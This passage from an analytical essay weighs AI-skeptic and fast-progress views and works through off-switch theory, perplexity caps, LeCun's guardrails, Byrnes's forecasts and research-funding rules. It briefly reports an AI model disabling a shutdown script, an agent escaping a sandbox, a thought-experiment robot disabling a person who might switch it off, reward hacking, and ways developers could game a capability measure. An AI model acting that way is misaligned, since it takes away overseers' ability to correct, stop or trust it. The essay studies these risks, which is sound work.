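which is less than 1 once e is above about 44%. The researchers were thinking of machines that might resist being switched off, but the calculation applies just as well to an agent that pays a company's bills. It suggests when such an agent should ask for approval, and why asking achieves nothing if the person approves everything.

A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues is a harder case. Suppose switching off leads to one outcome, staying on can lead to any of nine others, and a goal ranks the ten at random. The best outcome then requires staying on nine times out of ten. The theorem is about optimal agents, which always find the best plan, and a system that makes mistakes in long plans is far from optimal. But staying on may require only a very short plan. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a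 set of mathematics problems.

Much of this theory also assumes an agent that pursues its goal ruthlessly. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, lists three arguments for expecting such an agent. Ruthless systems may outcompete gentler ones, ruthless motives may win out over others within a single system, or training may produce ruthlessness directly. The third argument depends least on AI being highly capable, and the cheating described earlier already gives it some support.

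### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI, and each improved generation does so faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the end point, recursive self-improvement, as a system designing and developing its own successor without human help. The company reports that it delegates a growing share of its development work to AI but has not reached this point, and that reaching it is not inevitable.

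The premise is that improvements keep getting quicker. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, then

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24

so any number of improvements would fit into two years. If ideas get harder to find and each improvement takes 10% longer instead, the tenth alone takes 28 months. A lasting limit would end even the fast series early, and automated research would only bring AI to the limit sooner.

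*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a plan that depends on this premise. AI companies would disclose how they use their computers, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and the companies would shift computing away from making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on that use, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. With no explosion to delay, the cap would mostly slow useful research. The audits would still be informative, and some of the reallocation would still be useful. In the plan's illustration, the share of computing for classifiers that screen for misuse rises from 4% to 11%, and those classifiers are useful against fraudsters today.

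If only the present method is limited, the premise becomes plausible again, because language models that have hit their own limit could still help people find the design that gets past it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

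### A ceiling on how capable AI may become

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. This is a marked change from 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever warned in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be risky and might require something like a global surveillance regime.

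OpenAI's proposed ceiling on AI capability assumes that AI can go so far beyond human understanding that people lose control of it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks this could happen even with perfectly aligned AI. If AI has a lasting limit below the proposed ceiling, nobody will ever reach that ceiling. Downes (2026), commenting on OpenAI's post in *People must remain in control of the future*, already thinks the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That's too harsh on the principle but fair about the details. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit lies, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

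One part of OpenAI's proposal makes sense even without the premise. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and people need to monitor systems with limited abilities too. The company also reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a sandbox, which is a good reason to pause whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

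For a yardstick, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the correct next words the probabilities p₁, …, p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. A lower loss is better.

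Anthropic answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, with the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He also explained that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for good results.

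That is a large omission. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If the same is true of closed models, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a perplexity cap could at best halve the pace of progress.

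A cap could also make things worse. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that it would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. Models learn to cheat from being rewarded for results, so a cap meant to protect against a superintelligence that may never come could encourage cheating, which models already do.

Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. It would be harder to spot if a developer made the model with a perplexity of 4 give the right word a probability of one in a billion in one case out of a hundred. Its perplexity would rise to about 4.9, though it may be just as good at everything its developer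 cares about. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, provided that someone independent judges compliance. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and then leap ahead once the cap was lifted or somebody broke it.

Even an honest measure wouldn't show how much "smarter" one system is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a true scale, on which each point always means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree always means the same change in temperature.

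In the dispute with the skeptics, the main weakness of promises about perplexity is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, as the present method trains it to do. A system that learns from video and plans its actions does not have to predict text. If such a design succeeded, a developer could keep every promise about perplexity and still build something far more capable than the promises were meant to allow.

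### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun thinks the successor to language models can be safe by design. In a 2022 position paper and later talks, he described what he calls objective-driven AI. The system uses its world model to compare sequences of actions and carries out the one with the lowest cost. The designers write some of the costs themselves, and the system can't learn to change them. If ŝ is the predicted future, the system looks for actions that

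minimize Task(ŝ), subject to Gⱼ(ŝ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail j

For a kitchen robot, the task cost might measure how far dinner is from being ready, and one guardrail might forbid fast arm movements while the robot holds a knife near a person.

LeCun's design is attractive because its guardrails apply to every plan, including plans for situations that nobody thought of in training. A language model learns restraint from examples, and a clever prompt may get around that restraint. If LeCun's design worked as intended, a prompt could change the task but not the guardrails.

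Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised a basic difficulty in a public exchange with LeCun in 2019. Suppose a robot's only reward is 1 for fetching coffee, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Disabling that person raises the robot's expected reward from 0.99 to 1, so its best plan includes disabling them. LeCun replied that nobody sensible would leave out safeguard terms. He is right about Russell's example, since any penalty above 0.01 for disabling the person removes the incentive. But the designer has to anticipate each way the robot could avoid being switched off, and it could also lock the kitchen door or wait until everyone is asleep.

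A guardrail also checks the future that the world model predicts, which may differ from what happens. Suppose the robot considers 10,000 fast but dangerous plans, and the world model mistakes a dangerous plan for a safe one 0.1% of the time. About ten dangerous plans pass the guardrail, and because they are fast, the search will tend to choose one of them. Searching through more plans makes this more likely. This is Goodhart's law again, with the world model's prediction as the measure.

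In a 2023 reply to LeCun's paper, Byrnes argued that it left the central problem unsolved. A rule about knives is fairly easy to write, but nobody knows how to design a cost function that makes a system care about people. LeCun expects engineers to refine guardrails gradually, as they refined jet engines until flying became very safe. This is reasonable as long as early failures are small enough to learn from.

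### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, but he is more worried than most people who disagree. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help, however much developers improve them. People can do this, so some algorithm can, and he expects researchers to find it, probably in 5 to 25 years, though he is not confident in those numbers.

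His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex is a fairly uniform learning system whose design has to fit into a small genome, yet people used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. He thinks that once a system with that core does anything impressive, researchers would need 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, whereas *AI 2027* envisions millions. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be about enough hardware to train a system as capable and fast as a person.

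The brain shows that such a learner is possible, but not that people will find one soon. The guess about hardware rests on disputed views of what the brain computes, which Byrnes doesn't defend in that essay. He also expects language models to play only a supporting role in the discovery, like earlier research software. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that harder to believe, and he had used that problem to illustrate how an important idea can stay undiscovered for a long time.

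If he's right about the rest, much current policy targets the wrong systems. Tens of thousands of groups would be able to train a superintelligence, so auditing a few giant data centres would help only a little. He also thinks campaigns against language models shield the most dangerous research from criticism, because people working on replacements can present themselves as the campaigners' allies. Skeptics who persuade the public that language models are a dead end should take this concern seriously.

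LeCun and Byrnes both expect systems that plan with a learned model of the world, but they disagree, largely about whether anyone can write suitable goals for such systems. Byrnes studies how the brain's innate drives produce kindness and concern for others, hoping to find something programmers could imitate. If AI has a lasting limit, this work has little value beyond some neuroscience, but if only language models are limited, it may turn out to be some of the most important alignment work of the 2020s.

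### What each agenda depends on

To predict what would survive a change of method, we can ask what each piece of work needs in order to function.

| What the work needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| A model that works in text | Monitoring written reasoning, debate between models, limits on perplexity |
| Any learned network | Probes of internal states, detection of unfamiliar cases |
| Any optimizer | Research on reward hacking, theory about when an agent should ask |
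| The institutions around the system | DNA screening, software repair, incident reports |

Monitoring written reasoning would work poorly on LeCun's design, because its world model predicts compressed lists of numbers that nobody can read. A similar tool might replace it, since the planner compares explicit sequences of actions, and software could record which ones it rejected and why. Researchers would have to build that tool from scratch, but they could still apply a lesson Google learned by accident, that training against a warning sign can hide it.

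Probes should transfer better, because they require only a list of internal numbers and some labelled examples. Fel's team has already used related tools on a classifier of chest X-rays. Individual probes would still be useless on a new network, so researchers would have to refit them. A brain-like system that kept learning while in use would be harder to probe, because its internal states could drift until existing probes no longer worked.

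Programs such as the boat-racing agent were reward hacking before large language models existed, so the problem is already known to extend beyond them. The remedies transfer less easily. In Anthropic's experiment, telling a model during training that hacking is acceptable prevented wider misbehaviour, but this depends on the model understanding the words, and a planner that learned from video would not understand them.

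DNA screening would keep its value under a new method, because a dangerous sequence is the same whoever or whatever designed it. But a rule that regulates companies can lose its value even if nothing in it refers to how their models work. The $500 million revenue threshold in New York's RAISE Act makes sense while the strongest models are very expensive to train. If Byrnes is right that gaming cards would be enough, the law would miss nearly all the developers who mattered.

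### When restricting AI does harm

Some measures would do more harm than good if the skeptics are right. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Dario Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. If AI has a lasting limit, a long pause would delay better diagnoses and safer software to prevent something that would not have happened anyway.

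The sharpest dispute is over who may have powerful AI. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object that limiting it to a few approved holders would concentrate power and create single points of failure. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A country whose hospitals all relied on one of three licensed models would risk the same kind of failure.

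Their later reply to Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that restriction is brittle. Controls on nuclear weapons work tolerably well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals catch up within months, so governments would have to keep tightening the rules, eventually licensing models and restricting what researchers publish. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could then defeat the system, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other defences. They don't oppose some milder measures, such as testing a model before release, which could give defenders useful time.

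The case against openness starts from the fact that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that for some highly capable models, the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits. Nick Bostrom's 2019 thought experiment describes an extreme case, in which physicists discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current. Free access to that knowledge would be a disaster, and no amount of resilience would make it safe.

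Suppose each holder of a system has a probability q of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year, independently of the others. With N holders, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is one in a thousand, five holders create a risk of 0.5% and a thousand holders a risk of 63%. If q is one in ten million, a thousand holders create a risk of only 0.01%, and the dangers of concentrated power look much larger by comparison. A skeptic who thinks AI will never be able to do catastrophic damage is claiming that q is tiny. But q could be large even if AI falls short of AGI, since a narrow system might be good enough at designing viruses.

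Restricting a harmless model is also an easier mistake to correct than releasing a dangerous one. A government can lift the restriction later, although people miss out on the model's benefits in the meantime, whereas a company can't get back a model it has released. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that emergency powers tend to become permanent, but courts and officials eventually rolled back one of their own examples, the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software.

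Byrnes's forecast is a problem for both sides. If a superintelligence can run on a gaming card, licensing a few large developers won't keep it out of other people's hands, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But patching software and screening DNA orders wouldn't offer much protection against it either.

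## How should research effort be divided while the dispute is open?

A foundation that awards research grants next month must choose what to fund before it knows whether AI has a lasting limit. It can follow one of several standard rules for choosing under uncertainty, but these sometimes lead to different choices.

### Three rules and one example

Suppose the foundation can pay for research on reliability (distribution shift and abstention), interpretability, or agent theory (the goals and checks that a planning system would need). The numbers below are made up to show how the rules work. Each is the benefit of spending the same sum.

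| | Lasting limit | Limit of the present method | Skeptics wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability research | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Agent theory | 1 | 8 | 6 |

Reliability research is most valuable if AI's limits persist, because systems would keep failing in unfamiliar cases for decades. Agent theory is most valuable if a planning system replaces language models. Interpretability is most valuable if language models themselves become AGI, since a new method would force researchers to adapt their tools.

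One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. A project with benefits of 4, 3 and 7 would do worse than interpretability in every column, so the foundation could reject it without estimating any probabilities. None of the three options in the table dominates another.

To find an option's expected value, we multiply its benefit in each scenario by the probability of that scenario and add up the results. A funder who leans towards the skeptics might assign the scenarios probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. For her, reliability research has an expected value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 5.75. Another funder might assign them 20%, 30% and 50%.

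Minimax regret doesn't require assigning probabilities to the scenarios. An option's regret in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best option there, and the rule is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. Interpretability's regret is 3 under a lasting limit, 4 under a limit of the present method, and 0 if the skeptics are wrong, so its largest regret is 4.

| | Expected value at 50%, 25%, 25% | Expected value at 20%, 30%, 50% | Largest regret |
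|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability research | 5.75 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5.5 | 6.2 | 4 |
| Agent theory | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7 |

The skeptical funder should choose reliability research, by a narrow margin, and the other funder should choose interpretability. The two options are equally good if only the present method is limited, so neither funder needs exact probabilities to choose between them. Reliability research is the better choice if a lasting limit is more than 5/3 times as likely as the skeptics being wrong.

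Minimax regret avoids arguments about probabilities, but it gives a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a likely one. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which project the rule favors. Suppose a fourth project would bring a benefit of 15 if only the present method is limited, and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 8, so nobody following the rule would fund it. But adding it to the list raises the largest regret for both reliability research and interpretability to 11, because each would bring a benefit of only 4 in the scenario where the fourth project brings 15. The largest regret for agent theory stays at 7, so under the rule the foundation should now fund agent theory instead.

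The foundation can also split its money. With equal thirds, its largest regret would be 3.3, lower than for any single option. Splitting makes even more sense if returns diminish, as they usually do once the best researchers have grants. If quadrupling a budget only doubles its benefit, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the expected values. The skeptical funder's best split is then 42% for reliability, 38% for interpretability and 20% for agent theory, and the other funder's is 21%, 43.5% and 35.5%. The two would spend similar shares on interpretability, even though they would choose different areas if each could fund only one.

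### Work that companies would do anyway

The example so far assumes that nobody else would pay for the research. But companies already spend heavily on reliability because customers don't want agents that fail. Suppose, again for illustration, that 80% of the reliability research, 30% of the interpretability research and 10% of the agent theory would happen without the foundation. Its money then adds only the remaining 20%, 70% and 90%.

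| | Would happen anyway | Added value at 50%, 25%, 25% | Added value at 20%, 30%, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability research | 80% | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Interpretability | 30% | 3.85 | 4.34 |
| Agent theory | 10% | 3.6 | 5.04 |

Reliability research now ranks last for both funders. Interpretability adds more than reliability even under a lasting limit (3.5 compared with 1.6), so a committed skeptic would have no reason to prefer reliability. The second funder should switch to agent theory.

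In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas on how much they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something equally bad. He gave 1 out of 10 to robustness in unfamiliar conditions, 3 to the theory of agents and 8 to interpretability. He expected companies to pay for robustness themselves because they can't sell products that break when conditions change. He scored its neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and predicted 1 for 2030.

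Critch called his scores entirely subjective. They rate protection against extinction, so they don't measure what robustness is worth if AI stays limited. He also expected interpretability's neglect score to fall from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030. If companies did 70% of interpretability work anyway, its added value for the skeptical funder would drop to 1.65, well below that of agent theory.

Companies fix failures their customers notice. Agents got much better at freelance projects within about a year, without needing foundation funding. Companies do much less about failures that buyers can't see, such as those of Epic's original sepsis model, which many organisations were still using years after the Michigan study. They can also release products with obvious faults. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Google apparently never tested its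 Gemini image generator on historical figures before releasing it.

Companies may also lose the commercial incentive to improve their products before those products are safe enough. Critch calculated that each operation must be about 99.99994% safe for a million operations to have even a 55% chance of all going safely. A company whose product works 99.9% of the time may have little to gain from improving it, though a million uses would still produce about a thousand failures.

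The foundation should therefore fund only some kinds of reliability research. It can leave getting agents to finish their tasks to companies, and pay for research on silent failures and for tests that small hospitals can't afford. If only 30% of the work it pays for would happen anyway, and the benefits are the same as before, that work's added value for the skeptical funder is about 4.0, slightly more than interpretability's.

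People also disagree about which concerns researchers neglect. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI safety research concentrates too much on dangerous capabilities, and that we know very little about how criminals actually use AI. The AI Futures Project replied that papers on fairness, bias and similar concerns outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It counted over 400 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft alone, against perhaps 125 alignment researchers at all companies. The 125 is very rough, because it is a quarter of an old projection. Both sides could be right, since research on bias in hiring software, for example, doesn't show how criminals use AI.

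### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can justify a probability with records of similar events, as a car insurer does, or with a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroids. Forecasters have neither for human extinction by AI, so they can rely only on personal judgment.

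Those judgments vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist in forecasting put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting specialists said 0.12% or less.

We can't tell whom to believe from a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a forecast below 1%, even when the chance is one in a million. Under a standard scoring method, we would need around a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than someone without this habit.

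Their conclusion applies less strongly to a foundation than to a government. They object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a research grant restricts nobody. They also accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. But the probabilities in the example have the same weakness, because there is no record of past technologies that did or did not turn out to have a lasting limit on their intelligence.

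The AI Futures Project replies that refusing to estimate a risk doesn't remove it from the decision. Someone who does nothing because they are too uncertain to give a number is acting as if the risk were zero. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described people who doubted that the new coronavirus would cause a disaster, though they couldn't say exactly why. The AI Futures Project admits that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded. The coronavirus example shows that a lack of proof is not evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that 3% is a better estimate than 0.38%.

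If a funder seeking the highest expected benefit in the first table gives everything to reliability research, she is treating a lasting limit as at least 5/3 times as likely as the skeptics being wrong, even if she never writes down a probability. But a choice implies only a range of probabilities. Interpretability, for example, has the highest expected benefit with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and also with all three scenarios equally likely. A funder can therefore check whether her choice stays best under every estimate she finds believable, without settling on one.

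Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar for governments. They think policies should fit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented that the policies should also help if the risk is high. That is a fair correction, and the range should include the possibility that the skeptics are wrong. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, warns responsible skeptics against dismissing the prospect of imminent superintelligence, because many well-informed people take it seriously.

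### Policies that work if the assumptions fail

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. They sort measures for resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets |
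| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government |
| Defences that help whatever happens to AI | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers |
| Measures that help if AI is a normal technology | Competition, open release of models, several regulators instead of one |

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. The name fits in that the policies do little harm, but money spent on one can't go to another, so they can still cause regret in the sense used above. Protecting whistleblowers costs little, while reshaping labour markets could cost a great deal.

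Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the fourth group of measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control. These measures therefore fail the test of being harmless if the assumptions behind them are wrong, as does a long pause in AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend pursuing them, cautiously and with a readiness to change course. A government can reverse its competition policy, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The AI Futures Project also doubts that spreading AI widely makes it easier to respond to a shock. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more quickly with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

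The test rules out very little research. Reliability, interpretability and agent theory all have benefits in every column of the first table, so a foundation still has to compare them. Its task is easier than a regulator's in one respect, because it can fund two agendas at once, while a regulator can't both allow and forbid the release of the same model.

### What both camps would fund

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people on both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the two sides together to write the *Common Ground* article, which Asterisk published that November.

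They all agree that nobody has solved alignment for current systems. They want more research on monitoring models' written reasoning, mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight and how models generalize to cases unlike their training. They also think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe.

Agreement between people with different expectations carries some weight. If two funders agree on the benefits and both prefer one project to another, anyone whose probabilities lie between theirs should prefer it too, because expected value is linear in the probabilities. But the two camps agreed only that this research is worth doing, not that it is the best use of money. They also value it for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as one helpful measure among several. *AI 2027* treats it as essential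 for very capable systems, on the expectation that other ways of controlling them will fail.

The agreement also omits theory for new designs, which we would expect these two camps to overlook. *AI 2027* treats today's systems as forerunners of AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slow route through long experience in the real world. Neither camp puts much emphasis on a new design suddenly replacing language models, as Byrnes expects. In the first table, agent theory beats interpretability by 8 to 4 if only the present method is limited, but loses by 5 to 1 under a lasting limit and by 8 to 6 if the skeptics are wrong.

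Events in 2026 have overtaken several of the essay's forecasts. Both camps thought AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3. It has already done so on ARC-AGI-3, at least with the provider adapter. Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The Riemann proof counts against this, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that more proofs have kept coming, some from Google. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof makes it debatable whether AI produced it independently, but mathematics has plainly moved faster than either camp expected.

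The forecast that AI would speed up AI research, but not dramatically, is also in doubt. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

In the Asterisk essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI, which can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. A year later, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. This is a narrower milestone, which an AI company reaches when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

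These forecasts have moved in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the three medians for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031, and by that November they had moved later. Then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Good forecasters revise their estimates, but a foundation shouldn't commit ten years of funding based on a date that can shift this much within months. It could fund some projects that would help with current models within a year and others that would help only if there is more time.

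One of the essay's forecasts still looks sound. None of its authors would be very surprised if AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The best models of late 2026 still give inconsistent answers to easy questions about pictures, so they could make mistakes on a booking page too.

### Paying to settle the dispute

The Asterisk essay calls for measurements that would show early on which of its two futures is arriving. The example suggests how much such measurements could be worth. The skeptical funder expects a benefit of 5.75 from her best choice. If she knew which scenario was true before spending anything, she could get 8 in every case. She should be willing to spend up to 28% of her budget on finding out, because the remaining 72% would still bring her about 5.75.

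A study that established only whether the skeptics were wrong would raise her expected benefit to 7, which would justify spending up to 18%. The rest of the gain would come from learning whether a limit is lasting or specific to the present method. That is much harder, because no failure of today's systems can show that every future design will fail the same way.

A measurement is informative only if the two sides expect different results. Both camps in the Asterisk essay predicted high benchmark scores, so those scores don't help decide between them. How much AI speeds up AI development is a better measure. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems start designing their own successors. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) likewise defends the thesis "unless and until" there is a break of that kind, though he denies that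 any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Measurements of this speed-up are still poor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate how much faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. In their simplest model, the excess over normal speed doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo assumes that it doubles every 5 months, and that programmers will be working 20 times as fast when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. If AI now makes programmers s times as fast, that point is

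5 × log₂(19/(s − 1))

months away. His own estimate that s is 2 gives 21 months. Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026 put s at 4, which gives 13 months. An experiment by METR found at most 1.2, which METR considers too low, and that gives 33 months. Repeating a careful experiment every few months would narrow this range and would cost little compared with the decisions that depend on it.

Many skeptics already expect AI to do well at programming, where feedback is quick, so faster programming wouldn't settle the dispute with them. One reader of the Asterisk essay proposed a test they should find more relevant, whether AI can learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. This comes close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning.

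A foundation could pay for such a test on live websites, where agents would book the same trips many times and face changes they hadn't seen. Testers would count the agents that booked London instead of Paris and those that reported a booking they had never made. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that researchers with opposing views work together on studies. Before this one began, a skeptic and an *AI 2027* co-author could each write down the failure rate they expected. Even if the result persuaded neither of them, travellers could use it to decide how often to check their bookings.
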